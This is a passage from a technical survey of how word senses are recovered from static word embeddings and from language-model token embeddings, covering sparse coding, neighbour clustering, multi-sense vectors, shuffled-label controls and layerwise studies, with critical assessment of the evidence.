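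The 2,000 atoms are also too coarse for many dictionary senses, because WordNet lists far more senses than that. Khodak and colleagues get finer senses by building a small group of words for each pairing of a word with one of its atoms. The group starts with the word itself. At each step, the program adds the word that keeps the group's members most similar to one another and to the atom. For "fox", this method could distinguish the television channel Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox.

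### The police lineup test

Arora and colleagues used a test they call a police lineup to check whether atoms identify real senses. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in WordNet, and college students chose eight related words to describe each sense. The animal sense of "bat", for example, became "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program receives a word and a list of candidate senses, some belonging to that word and the rest chosen at random from other words, and has to pick out the true ones.

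When the program chose four answers from 20 candidates, it reached 65% precision and 75% recall. Picking four at random would give about 18% precision and 20% recall. Precision could not exceed about 88%, because the program always gave four answers and the words have 3.5 senses on average. Graduate students who were not native English speakers, but had used English for seven to ten years, did about as well as the program.

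This is good evidence that the method can recognise a word's senses, but it doesn't show how much the atoms contribute. The atoms were too coarse, so the program also scored each candidate on its similarity to the word's ordinary vector. Comparing these results with those of a version that used only the ordinary vector would show how much the atoms add.

The random wrong answers also make the test easier. Most come from unrelated topics, so the program rarely has to distinguish between close senses. And it only has to recognise the true senses in the list, which is easier than finding them without help.

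### Sense induction at SemEval 2010

Word sense induction is the harder task of grouping a word's occurrences by meaning without a list of senses. *SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition on this task with 50 nouns and 50 verbs. People had labelled the 8,915 test passages, mostly from the news, with an average of 3.8 senses per word.

To test atoms this way, Arora and colleagues estimate how likely each of the word's atoms is to apply in each passage. An atom is more likely if it has a large weight in the word's vector and fits the other words in the passage. They average the atoms, weighted by these probabilities, to get one vector per passage, and then sort the passages into a chosen number of clusters.

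The competition used two scores that favour different numbers of clusters. V-measure combines homogeneity, which is high when each cluster contains a single sense, with completeness, which is high when each sense stays in a single cluster:

homogeneity = 1 − H(sense | cluster) / H(sense)

completeness = 1 − H(cluster | sense) / H(cluster)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so homogeneity is the fraction of the uncertainty about a passage's sense that disappears once we know its cluster. V-measure is 2hc / (h + c), where h is homogeneity and c is completeness.

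The paired F-score is based on pairs of passages instead. Precision is the share of pairs in the same cluster that also have the same sense, and recall is the share of pairs with the same sense that are also in the same cluster. The F-score combines the two in the same way.

Suppose ten sentences contain "apple", seven about the company and three about the fruit. The table shows both scores for four ways of grouping them.

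| Grouping | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0 | 0.70 |
| Every sentence on its own | 0.42 | 0 |
| Fruit separate, company split into four and three | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Fruit and company in one cluster each | 1 | 1 |

Putting all the sentences in one cluster gives no information about the senses, so V-measure is zero. The F-score is high, though, because most pairs of sentences share the common company sense. Putting each sentence in its own cluster makes every cluster perfectly homogeneous but leaves no pairs to count toward the F-score. The third grouping finds the fruit sense without a mistake, yet its F-score is lower than that of the single cluster.

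The real results show the same conflict:

| Method | V-measure (%) | F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 0 | 63.5 |
| Four random clusters | 4.4 | 31.9 |
| Hermit, a competition entry with about 11 clusters per word | 16.2 | 26.7 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| Atoms, two clusters | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Atoms, five clusters | 11.5 | 46.4 |

With five clusters, atoms have a higher V-measure and a slightly lower F-score than the method of Neelakantan and colleagues, which trains several vectors per word. Atoms are clearly better than random on both measures. However, no version beat the F-score for putting all of a word's passages in one cluster, and none of the 26 systems in the original competition did either. Manandhar and colleagues concluded that the field lacked an unbiased way to score clusters.

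Later systems did much better on both scores at once. A method based on the contextual model BERT has a V-measure of 40.4 and an F-score of 71.3 on HyperAI's leaderboard *Word Sense Induction On Semeval 2010 Wsi 1*. Atoms can show that a static vector contains several senses, but BERT is far better for identifying which one a sentence uses.

### Clustering a word's neighbours

The other approach starts from a word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "apple" include both fruits and computer products, and the fruits are closer to each other than to the computer products. Linking each pair of similar neighbours should therefore produce two dense groups with few links between them.

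Pelevina, Arefyev and colleagues (2017), in *Making Sense of Word Embeddings*, turn this into a method for existing vectors:

1. Find the word's 200 nearest neighbours and leave out the word itself.
2. Link each neighbour to the words most similar to it, if they are also among the 200.
3. Group the neighbours with an algorithm called Chinese Whispers and discard very small groups.
4. Average the vectors in each group, giving more weight to words closer to the original word. The result is an approximate sense vector.

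Chinese Whispers begins with every neighbour in its own group. Each neighbour then repeatedly joins the group to which it has the strongest links, until the groups stop changing. The algorithm does not require a preset number of senses, but fewer links in step 2 usually produce more groups.

The nearest neighbours of "table" include "tray", "diagram", "bucket" and "brackets". The method separates them into a furniture group and a data group. It misses the negotiating table and the water table, which are also in a list of senses compiled by crowdworkers.

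The team tested the method on passages for 1,012 common nouns, whose labels covered an average of 2.26 senses per noun. From word2vec vectors, the method found an average of 1.56 senses per noun. When all senses were equally represented in the test, even a perfect choice among the groups would have been correct for only 48% of passages, because many senses had no matching group. The best actual F-score with these groups was 0.39.

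More groups cover more senses but are harder to choose between. The team varied the number of groups using a different similarity measure, based on grammar. With 1.64 groups per word, a perfect choice of group could label 49% of passages, and the actual F-score was 0.38. With 5.13 groups per word, a perfect choice could label 72%, but the actual F-score fell to 0.28.

Logacheva, Teslenko and colleagues (2020), in *Word Sense Disambiguation for 158 Languages using Word Embeddings Only*, try to stop the most common sense from dominating a word's nearest neighbours. They subtract each neighbour's vector from the word's vector and look for the word closest to the result. Subtracting "Java" from "python", for example, leads to "snake". The method resembles removing a known sense, but it uses each neighbour in turn as the unwanted sense.

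The program keeps "Java" and "snake" only if both are among the original neighbours of "python", and it never links them to each other. It drops a programming term if the term's opposite is not among those neighbours, which shrinks the dominant group. The Chinese Whispers algorithm then clusters the remaining words. For "Ruby", the program dropped 13 of the 50 neighbours and separated the rest into gems, women's names, programming languages, Ruby programming tools and alternative spellings.

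On the SemEval 2013 sense induction test, this method scored 0.229 on the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct senses. Pelevina and colleagues' method scored 0.197 but used different embeddings, so the subtraction may not explain the difference. Always choosing the most frequent sense scored 0.455.

The improved method tends to find too many senses. It found 12.6 per word for the English words in SimLex-999, compared with 6.5 in WordNet. It split "apple" into about a dozen groups, including separate ones for iPhones, MacBooks, insults aimed at the company, and the single word "Adam". One group covered the fruit, with words such as "Honeycrisp" and "pear", and another contained misspelled fruit words. These groups reflect real patterns in how people use "apple", but few are separate meanings.

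### Comparing the two approaches

Both approaches have trouble with rare senses, for different reasons. In neighbour clustering, words related to the rare sense may not be close enough to count among the nearest neighbours, as happened with the animal sense of "fox". Pelevina and colleagues also found that neighbours often belonged to the dominant sense, even when other senses were well represented in the training text.

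Sparse coding doesn't require the rare sense to have close neighbours, so it may find senses that a list of nearest neighbours omits. But the sense must carry enough weight to stand out from noise. In pseudoword experiments, when one word was r times as common as the other, the common word's weight was roughly 1 and the rarer word's was roughly 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r. The rarer word's weight was about 0.5 when its partner was 10 times as common. When its partner was 50 times as common, the weight fell to about 0.15, which is close to the level where chance matches become a problem.

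A rare sense also needs an atom, and atoms go mainly to topics that many words share. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a set of atoms that is too small recovers the most common atoms first. A sense from a specialised field could be prominent in one word's vector and still get no atom, because too few other words use it.

The approaches also divide meanings differently. Sparse coding allows at most five atoms per word, and words can share an atom, as "tie" in its clothing sense can with "jacket" and "shoe". Neighbour clustering can find any number of groups, but each group belongs to a single word. Chang, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Graph-based Word Sense Induction by Distributional Inclusion Vector Embeddings*, combine the approaches by learning shared topics and then clustering the topics relevant to each word. This clustering might merge the topics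 for the dates, flowers and climate of "spring" into a single season sense. The paper reports sense groups similar to or better than those of earlier methods, with much less computation.

Neither approach needs the original text to propose senses, which is a major advantage over training a separate vector for each sense. Logacheva and colleagues could therefore use published vectors to cover 158 languages, at an average of 6.5 hours of computing per language. Applying the senses to real passages can require more than the vectors. Arora and colleagues also need word frequencies and a sample of text, while Logacheva and colleagues compare the average vector of the passage with the vector of one representative word from each group.

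### Sparse autoencoders on static vectors

Recent work on splitting vectors into shared parts mostly uses sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for example, applies them to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns a vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them. These numbers play the same role as the weights on atoms, but the network learns to calculate them directly instead of searching for the best atoms for each vector.

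Static word vectors have received less attention. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and, for comparison, on random vectors. The two sets of results differed less than when the team used artificial data built from sparse parts in place of GloVe. This suggests that GloVe vectors are less well described as combinations of a few parts than data built that way, but the team didn't test whether the parts correspond to word senses.

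Their main experiment gives a reason for caution in judging parts by how easy they are to interpret. Sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights often received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. The parts from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing.

Atoms of discourse could look meaningful for a similarly simple reason. Any direction that points into a dense group of related words will have a sensible list of neighbours, whether or not it helps explain ambiguous words. A useful control would be to repeat the lineup test with the vectors of 2,000 ordinary words in place of the 2,000 atoms. If the scores stayed the same, the learned atoms would add little to what the neighbours already show.

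## Deciding whether an ambiguous word needs several vectors

Probing, removal and sparse coding all start from a vector that already mixes the senses of "apple". Anyone with the training text can avoid the mixing by grouping occurrences of "apple" that have similar contexts and training a separate vector for each group, which produces a multi-sense embedding. The benefits have often been small, and the embedding takes longer to train and is harder to use, because the user has to match each "apple" in a new text with one of its vectors.

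### Clustering a word's occurrences

Schütze (1998), in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination*, also uses the example of "suit". To separate its legal and clothing senses, he went back to the individual occurrences:

1. Build a vector for every word from counts of the words that occur near it, here in 60.5 million words of New York Times news.
2. For each occurrence of "suit", add up the vectors of the surrounding words, giving more weight to words that occur in few documents. The sum represents that context.
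3. Sort these context vectors into a number of clusters chosen in advance.
4. Average the context vectors in each cluster to get a sense vector.

A new occurrence of "suit" gets the sense whose vector is closest to the vector of its context. Two contexts can be similar without sharing any words, because different words can have similar vectors. "Judge" and "statute" do, so a sentence containing one can join a cluster of sentences containing the other.

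The number of clusters determines how finely the method divides a word's senses. With only a few clusters, it splits "space" into outer space and physical extent. With about ten, it also separates office space from exhibition space.

Schütze used the clusters to sort occurrences by meaning. Reisinger and Mooney's *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning* (2010) used them to replace a word's single vector with several sense-specific ones. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to neural word embeddings in 2012. According to Li and Jurafsky's *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?* (2015), the 2010 and 2012 methods both cluster the contexts first, with a fixed number of senses per word, then label each occurrence with its cluster and learn a vector for each label.

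A fixed number gives "frog" as many senses as "run". Neelakantan and colleagues let the number vary by starting a new sense whenever a context is too different from the existing clusters. Li and Jurafsky replaced this fixed threshold with a random choice called a Chinese restaurant process, in which each occurrence either joins an existing sense or starts a new one:

P(existing sense) ∝ N × (how well the context fits that sense)

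P(new sense) ∝ γ × (how well the context fits a new sense)

N is the number of occurrences the sense already has, and γ controls how readily new senses appear. Suppose "apple" has 90 company occurrences and 10 fruit ones, and a new context scores 0.5 for fit with the fruit sense and 0.1 with the company sense. The company sense still gets the larger weight, 9 (90 × 0.1) against 5 (10 × 0.5). The process can therefore assign uses of a rare sense to the dominant one, so training separate vectors doesn't fully solve the problem of rare senses.

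### Labelling senses with a language model

More recent methods get better sense labels from a contextual model and then train static vectors on the labelled text. *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* (Eyal, Sadde and colleagues, 2021) used BERT to predict the five most likely substitutes for each word in English Wikipedia. For "bass", the substitutes might include "tenor" and "baritone" in one sentence and "perch" and "shark" in another.

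For each word, the program samples up to 1,000 random occurrences and uses BERT to propose substitutes for the word in each one. It links two substitutes if BERT proposes both for the same occurrence, and groups of densely linked substitutes become the senses. The program then gives every remaining occurrence the sense whose substitutes overlap most with its own. "I caught a bass" becomes "I caught@0 a bass@2", and word2vec learns a vector for each labeled form as if it were an ordinary word.

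The method found an average of 3.13 senses per word across about 16,000 words, including five for "bass": the instrument, the low register, the fish, the voice and the sense in "drum and bass". Storing substitutes takes less than 20 gigabytes, compared with over 8 terabytes for BERT's vectors for every occurrence. The whole process cost less than $150.

Two people labelled 2,000 Wikipedia passages containing 20 ambiguous words, without seeing the program's senses. They then applied their own labels to the program's clusters. The program's F1 was 87.5%, compared with 49.7% for always choosing the most frequent sense. This score does not penalise splitting a sense in two, because the annotators could give both clusters the same label. They merged about two of the seven clusters per word. Very rare senses may be lost, since a sense that accounts for 1% of a word's uses occurs only about ten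 times in a sample of 1,000.

### Results on language tasks

Li and Jurafsky tested whether separate sense vectors improve performance on practical language tasks. They trained ordinary skip-gram vectors and sense vectors on the same text and used each as input to the same neural networks. They represented each word in a sentence by the average of its sense vectors, weighted by how likely each sense was in that context. They also joined this 50-dimensional average to a 50-dimensional ordinary vector and compared the result with a 100-dimensional ordinary vector.

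| Task | Ordinary, 50 | Senses, 50 | Ordinary, 100 | Ordinary + senses, 100 | Ordinary, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Relations between nouns | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Sentence relatedness, LSTM | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.850 |
| Finding names | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
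| Sentiment, film reviews | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
| Sentiment, Stanford Treebank | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.854 |

The scores for relatedness are correlations with human ratings, and the scores for the other tasks are accuracies. At equal size, the sense vectors were significantly better only in the first three rows, by 0.008 to 0.014. The p-values there were between 0.017 and 0.042, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for 14 comparisons. Still, six p-values below 0.05 are more than chance would usually produce, so there is probably a small benefit.

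Increasing ordinary vectors from 50 to 100 dimensions helped about as much as switching to sense vectors, and ordinary vectors with 300 dimensions scored best in every row except the fourth.

The tasks that didn't benefit don't require the network to distinguish a word's senses. The senses of a word like "good" mostly express the same sentiment, and a word that isn't a name in one sense usually isn't a name in the others. The advantage on relatedness was also no longer statistically significant when Li and Jurafsky switched to an LSTM, a network that is better at selecting which information to keep. They suggest that such networks can extract the relevant part of a mixed vector by themselves.

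### Controls with shuffled senses

Sense vectors had seemed more successful on word similarity, where the aim is to match people's ratings of how similar two words are, such as "table" and "chair". In Li and Jurafsky's test on SCWS, a dataset that presents each word in a sentence, the correlation with these ratings rose from 64.6 to 67.0 out of 100. *Coming to Your Senses* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2018) asked whether such gains come from separating senses.

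The first experiment used vectors trained on text with known senses: a corpus of 1.5 million words with senses labelled by hand, and versions of Wikipedia with pseudowords made from either random or related pairs of words. Averaging over a word's true sense vectors gave lower similarity scores than a single vector in all six comparisons, although correct senses should improve the scores most if separating senses helps. With the hand-labelled corpus, the sense vectors scored 41.3 on WordSim-353, which presents words without context, compared with 44.7 for single vectors. On SCWS, they scored 62.6 compared with 64.0.

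This result is weaker evidence against sense vectors than it seems, because averaging over all the senses ignores the sentences that SCWS provides and gives a rare sense as much weight as a common one. Dubossarsky and colleagues chose averaging because earlier studies usually got their best results from it, and much worse ones from selecting a single sense.

The second experiment is more damaging to the earlier claims. The team took two published methods, one by Li and Jurafsky and another by Mancini and colleagues that takes its senses from a lexical database, and shuffled the sense labels among each word's occurrences. The number and sizes of the groups stayed the same, but the groups no longer corresponded to senses. The table shows how far the average over the sense vectors beat the single vector.

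| Source of the senses | Test | Gain with original labels | Gain with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant process | WordSim-353 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Chinese restaurant process | SCWS | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Lexical database | WordSim-353 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Lexical database | SCWS | 4.9 | 2.8 |

In three of the four rows, meaningless senses helped about as much as the original ones, or more. In the last row, shuffling removed over 40% of the gain, so real senses may have contributed something there. When the team reran the first method, its single vectors scored only 58.9 on SCWS, compared with the 64.6 that Li and Jurafsky reported, and a weak baseline makes any gain larger.

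Randomly splitting words' occurrences in an ordinary skip-gram model had a smaller and less consistent effect. The score on SCWS rose from 65.7 to 67.3, almost exactly the gain Neelakantan and colleagues had reported for their senses, but the score on WordSim-353 fell from 70 to 69.8.

Dubossarsky and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. If each word has a whole population of vectors, one for each context, the average similarity between two words x and y is

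E[x · y] = E[x] · E[y] + cov(x, y)

One vector per word estimates only the first term on the right. They argue that splitting a word's occurrences gives several estimates of each vector and so reduces the error from leaving out the covariance. However, averaging the dot products over every pair of sense vectors gives exactly the dot product of the two average vectors, so this still leaves out the covariance. The gain may instead come from averaging several separately trained vectors, which cancels some of the random error in each.

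Whether or not this explanation is right, the shuffling experiment shows that a higher similarity score is poor evidence that a model has separated a word's senses. Nobody has shown the same for the part-of-speech and relation tasks, since the team shuffled labels only for word similarity.

Translation is another way to check whether a word's separate vectors stand for separate concepts. A linear map can carry Hungarian word vectors into a space of English ones, where the closest English words serve as translations. If a Hungarian word's vectors represent different senses, their translations should differ in meaning. The vectors for "futó" lead to "runner" and "bishop" (the chess piece), but those for "hulladék" lead to "litter", "garbage" and "rubbish", which mean much the same thing. Many of the splits that produce different English words are between near-synonyms, so the vectors do not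 reliably match separate concepts.

### Adding the vector of a context word

A simpler alternative is to keep one vector per word and use the context to select the sense. The earlier toy vector for apple is (0.72, 0.56), with fruit = (1, 0) and company = (0.6, 0.8). Adding a context word whose vector is also (1, 0) gives (1.72, 0.56). This raises the cosine with fruit from 0.79 to 0.95 and lowers the cosine with company from 0.96 to 0.82.

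In *One Representation per Word*, Kober, Weeds and colleagues (2017) compared this kind of addition with SENSEMBED, a published set of sense vectors. They first used pairs of short phrases that people had rated for similarity. Adding the word2vec vectors of the words in each phrase gave an average correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, while the best method for combining sense vectors reached 0.39. Choosing the senses that made two phrases most similar worked poorly because it found resemblances that people don't see, such as between "buy land" and "leave house".

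They also built a harder test from dictionary examples. Given a sentence about a "black smear campaign", the program has to find the other sentence that uses "black" in the same sense. The correct answer mentions "black hatred", while the wrong ones are about a black mood, a black sense of humour and black coffee. For each sentence, the program adds the vector for "black" to those of nearby words, then picks the sentence whose total is most similar to that of the given sentence.

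For nouns with five candidate senses and four context words on each side, word2vec was correct 57% of the time and SENSEMBED 53%. Counting the words that the sentences had in common gave 45%, and guessing gave 19%. SENSEMBED's sense vectors did better than word2vec in a few other conditions, such as adjectives with two senses, where they scored 75% and word2vec 71%. Giving SENSEMBED automatic sense labels for the test sentences raised its score on the five-sense nouns only from 53% to 54%. The amount of context made a bigger difference. With one word on each side instead of four, word2vec's accuracy on those nouns was 44%.

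Kober and colleagues' test only weakly supports their conclusion that addition recovers sense-specific information from the ambiguous word's vector. The same vector for "black" goes into the total for every sentence, so the differences between the candidates come from the other words. In the toy example too, the context word alone has a cosine of 1 with fruit, and adding "apple" lowers it. A fair control would compare the contexts without the ambiguous word. But the source of the information hardly matters to someone who just wants to know which sense a sentence uses.

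### When a separate vector is worth having

Most standard tasks depend mainly on the common senses of words. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested their two kinds of summed vector on five tasks: classifying mentions of people, places and other things in context, judging sentiment in product reviews and in film reviews, separating subjective from objective sentences, and recognising paraphrases.

The frequency-weighted sums scored higher than the equal-weight ones on all five tasks, by 3.8 points on mentions, 3.2 on both kinds of review, 1.5 on subjectivity and 0.2 on paraphrases. Equal weights had done better in the probing tests, where they made rare senses easiest to detect. With equal weights, the program classified "Friday" as a place in a sentence about an announcement made that day, because a rare sense of the word refers to a mountain. Public GloVe vectors, trained on much more text,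 scored 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than the frequency-weighted sums on every task except mentions, so better training data mattered about as much as the balance between senses.

Separate vectors help more when there is no sentence to show which sense is meant. Eyal and colleagues built a test in which a program has to find the word that doesn't belong in a group. One group contains Greek gods such as Zeus, Hades and Athena, along with "Nike", which most text uses for the shoe company. A single vector for "Nike" is likely to lie far from the other gods, so the program may pick it instead of the real outlier, such as "Sparta". The program was right in 68% of 200 cases with ordinary word2vec vectors and 86% with the new sense vectors. It reached only 73% with an older set of sense vectors, so the quality of the senses matters too. The test used only 25 groups, all designed around an ambiguous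 word, so the gain on ordinary word lists would probably be smaller.

The same sense vectors performed much worse when the task required context. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, their accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When verbs are sorted into categories, the other verbs in a category can indicate which sense of a verb is meant, as a sentence otherwise would. In *When Polysemy Matters*, Soper and Koenig (2022) used BERT to represent 825 verbs that people had sorted into 17 broad classes, first with a single average vector per verb and then with several vectors per verb. Clustering the separate vectors gave an F1 of 0.743, compared with 0.398 for the averages. The average for "freeze" was grouped with violent verbs such as "choke" and "smash", while its separate vectors were grouped with cooking verbs and with verbs such as "stop"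 and "delay".

Some of this large gain may come from giving each verb more chances to match its class. With separate vectors, a verb appeared in three clusters on average, although people put it in an average of only 1.14 classes. Soper and Koenig removed duplicates within a cluster, but a verb in several clusters could still match its class in any of them.

The advantage of separate vectors disappeared when Soper and Koenig divided each broad class into finer categories, using people's judgements of how similar its verbs were. The single averages scored 0.643 and the separate vectors 0.582. Within a class of cooking verbs, the other verbs already make clear which sense of "stew" is relevant. They also suggest that people who judge similarity without context may draw on all of a word's uses, which a single average combines.

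Static vectors remain in use for both kinds of task. In 2025, Carlson and colleagues still saw a role for them in models that need little computing power. Such models often receive whole sentences, so one larger vector per word is usually a better choice than several. The same applies to summarising the topics of a collection of texts, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* did in 2026, because each passage supplies many other words as context.

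When a word is looked up in isolation, however, there may be no sentence to show which sense is meant. Eyal and colleagues mention this problem for extending a list of related terms and finding a word's broader category. It also arises in search, where someone who types only "Oracle" could want the prophet or the software company. Their search system lets the user choose between senses, so a scientist can ask for "swine" in the influenza sense without writing a sentence to clarify it. A single vector, however large, may retain too little information to find the right passages, especially for a rare sense.

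## Doing the same with the token embeddings of language models

A language model also starts from a table of fixed vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 50,257 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers. The token "bat" gets the same vector in a sentence about caves as in one about baseball. Most models keep capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" usually have separate vectors, but a sentence that begins with "Apple" can be about the company or the fruit.

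Word2vec's end product is a table of word vectors, whereas a language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and its attention part brings in information from other words in the text. A token embedding therefore doesn't have to hold a word's senses in any usable form. It could be an arbitrary label, with the later layers storing all its meanings. Methods that work on static embeddings might then find no senses in it.

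### Which layers settle the sense

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed about 160 homonyms through each of three models. They put each word in two sentences that used it in different senses, such as a grizzly "bear" and someone who couldn't "bear" her grief. After every layer, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's two vectors. The table gives means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

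| Model | Number of layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer again. Words with related senses, such as "mouse", followed almost the same pattern. The models' predictions of the next token kept diverging until the last layers, so the distinction remains even when the cosine shows less of it. Anyone who looks only at the final layer could miss it, so the software described in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) plots every layer.

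Scott and colleagues also took a word's vector from one sentence and inserted it into the other. With vectors from late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. Such a high overlap is almost guaranteed, because the model calculates its prediction from this vector and few layers are left to change it. The middle layers are more informative, where the overlap was already 66% to 79%, compared with 23% to 34% in the early layers.

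However, these distances reflect more than word sense. The models process text from left to right, so the vector for "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" can't reflect "river", which comes later. As a control, the team compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama, the distance was 0.22, well below the 0.55 for homonyms. This rules out word order as the main cause, but the reordered sentences share all their words, unlike the homonym sentences. Two unrelated sentences that use the same sense would be a fairer comparison.

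*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) also points to the middle layers. The team trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and children's stories, after replacing half the occurrences of word pairs such as "marmalade" and "structure" with pseudowords such as "structalade". When a test sentence also mentioned marmalade, the vector at the end of the sentence moved towards the marmalade sense, mostly in the middle layers. Without that mention, it leaned towards the more frequent of the two words. The word "marmalade" itself could explain part of the movement. The vector didn't move for pseudowords made from similar words, such as "papango" for mango and papaya, which is some evidence against this explanation, although such similar senses leave little room for movement.

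The same study found no change in the input embeddings as the number of pseudowords grew. This is weak evidence about ambiguous tokens, because the team measured the spread and entropy of the whole embedding table, which 50 new words would hardly affect. The tokeniser also split the pseudowords into pieces already in its vocabulary, so "structalade" never had a vector of its own.

A different kind of test gave nearly the opposite pattern. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes trained on each layer of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to identify which of 1,000 common senses a word had. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered later, but didn't exceed its level in the early layers. Both results can be right. The word itself is easy to identify from the early layers, and a probe that identifies it will often be correct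 just by choosing its usual sense. Accuracy on each word's less common senses alone would better measure where the model uses context.

Language models disambiguate words at least partly through attention. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found attention heads (the units that make up attention) that help disambiguate words in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Disabling these heads made disambiguation worse, especially in the smaller model. Some of these heads in the smaller model were highly sensitive to the position and part of speech of the word that indicates the intended sense.

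### Reading and moving tokens along antonym directions

Token embeddings carry information about what words mean. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They built each of 28 directions, such as "kind" versus "cruel", by averaging the embedding differences within ten pairs of antonyms. They then scored each word by the cosine between its token embedding and the direction.

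They compared these readings for 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across properties. No layer has processed the word yet, so the embedding table itself holds a good deal of graded meaning.

Many pairs of directions also had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas two random directions in a space of over 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 or less. The cosine between two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's corresponding survey ratings were related. Three combined dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation in the 28 readings, compared with about 11% if the readings had been unrelated.

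Kozlowski and colleagues then moved the embeddings of individual tokens. They added a step of 0.35 times the embedding's length along one direction, rescaled the result to the original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call it "kind". Across all pairs of directions, this off-target effect rose in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the 1B model, the probability of the answer changed by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but followed the same pattern.

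Part of this result follows from geometry, as it does for static vectors. If a token is at right angles to two directions whose cosine with each other is 0.3, a step of 0.35 along one changes the reading on the other by 0.35 × 0.3 / 1.06 ≈ 0.10. The experiment also shows that the change persists through dozens of nonlinear layers and affects the model's answers. However, the model had to choose between the same antonyms that defined the directions. A test with other words for the same properties would better show whether the shift changed the word's meaning or only its closeness to those particular tokens.

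The team also tried to make the directions more independent by first transforming the table to even out its variation in all directions, a method other researchers had proposed for reducing off-target effects. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which suggests that the overlaps between directions carry information about meaning. Directions for senses probably overlap in the same way, so removing the company sense from a token for "Apple" would likely change other properties too.

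### Asking GPT-J to define a moved vector

We can examine a static embedding only through its neighbours or with a probe. With a language model, we can also insert a changed vector into a prompt and see how the model continues it. In *Mapping the semantic void*, a series of posts from 2023 and 2024, Watkins replaced a token's vector in GPT-J with an edited one and asked the model to complete "A typical definition of" followed by the word.

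In one set of edits, Watkins used directions for spelling. Linear probes had found a direction for each letter of the alphabet, and the one closest to a token's vector matched the token's first letter 98% of the time. Watkins subtracted multiples of the "H" component from the vector for "hatred". Subtracting the component once, which made the vector orthogonal to the "H" direction, left the model's definition as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility toward someone or something". Subtracting ten times as much gave the same definition. At 20 times, the definition became circular, and at 40 times it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

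The edit could therefore remove the first letter without damaging the meaning, as we would expect if letter and meaning lie along nearly orthogonal directions. The strange definitions after larger steps are unrelated to spelling, because pushing tokens in random directions had the same effect. Without this comparison, someone might have concluded that GPT-J links the letter H with membership of groups.

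GPT-J also usually produced definitions about group membership for random points near the average of all token embeddings and for points very far from it. Watkins reports in a comment on the post that prompting for the definition of an empty string also gives "A person who is a member of a group". This looks like the model's default when it has nothing to define. Prompting therefore has the same weakness as listing nearest neighbours, because it produces a fluent answer even when the vector means nothing.

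GPT-J's token embeddings also share a large common component, their average, which affects any measurement with cosines. The average has a length of about 1.72, while a typical token embedding has a length of about 2 and lies about 1 from the average. If the tokens' differences from the average are roughly orthogonal to each other and to the average, two unrelated tokens will have a cosine of about 1.72² / 2² ≈ 0.74. Subtracting the average from each embedding before computing cosines removes this component. Directions made from differences between tokens don't have this problem, because the average cancels out.

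*Mapping the semantic void II* (2024) moves a token's embedding directly towards or away from this average. GPT-J still described "broccoli" as a vegetable at more than 100 times its normal distance. About halfway to the average, the definition changed to a member of the British royal family. Direction from the average seems to affect the definition much more than distance does, at least outside the central region. Commenters on the first post pointed out that GPT-J rescales vectors before each layer uses them, which could explain some of this.

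### Mixing two words in text and in images

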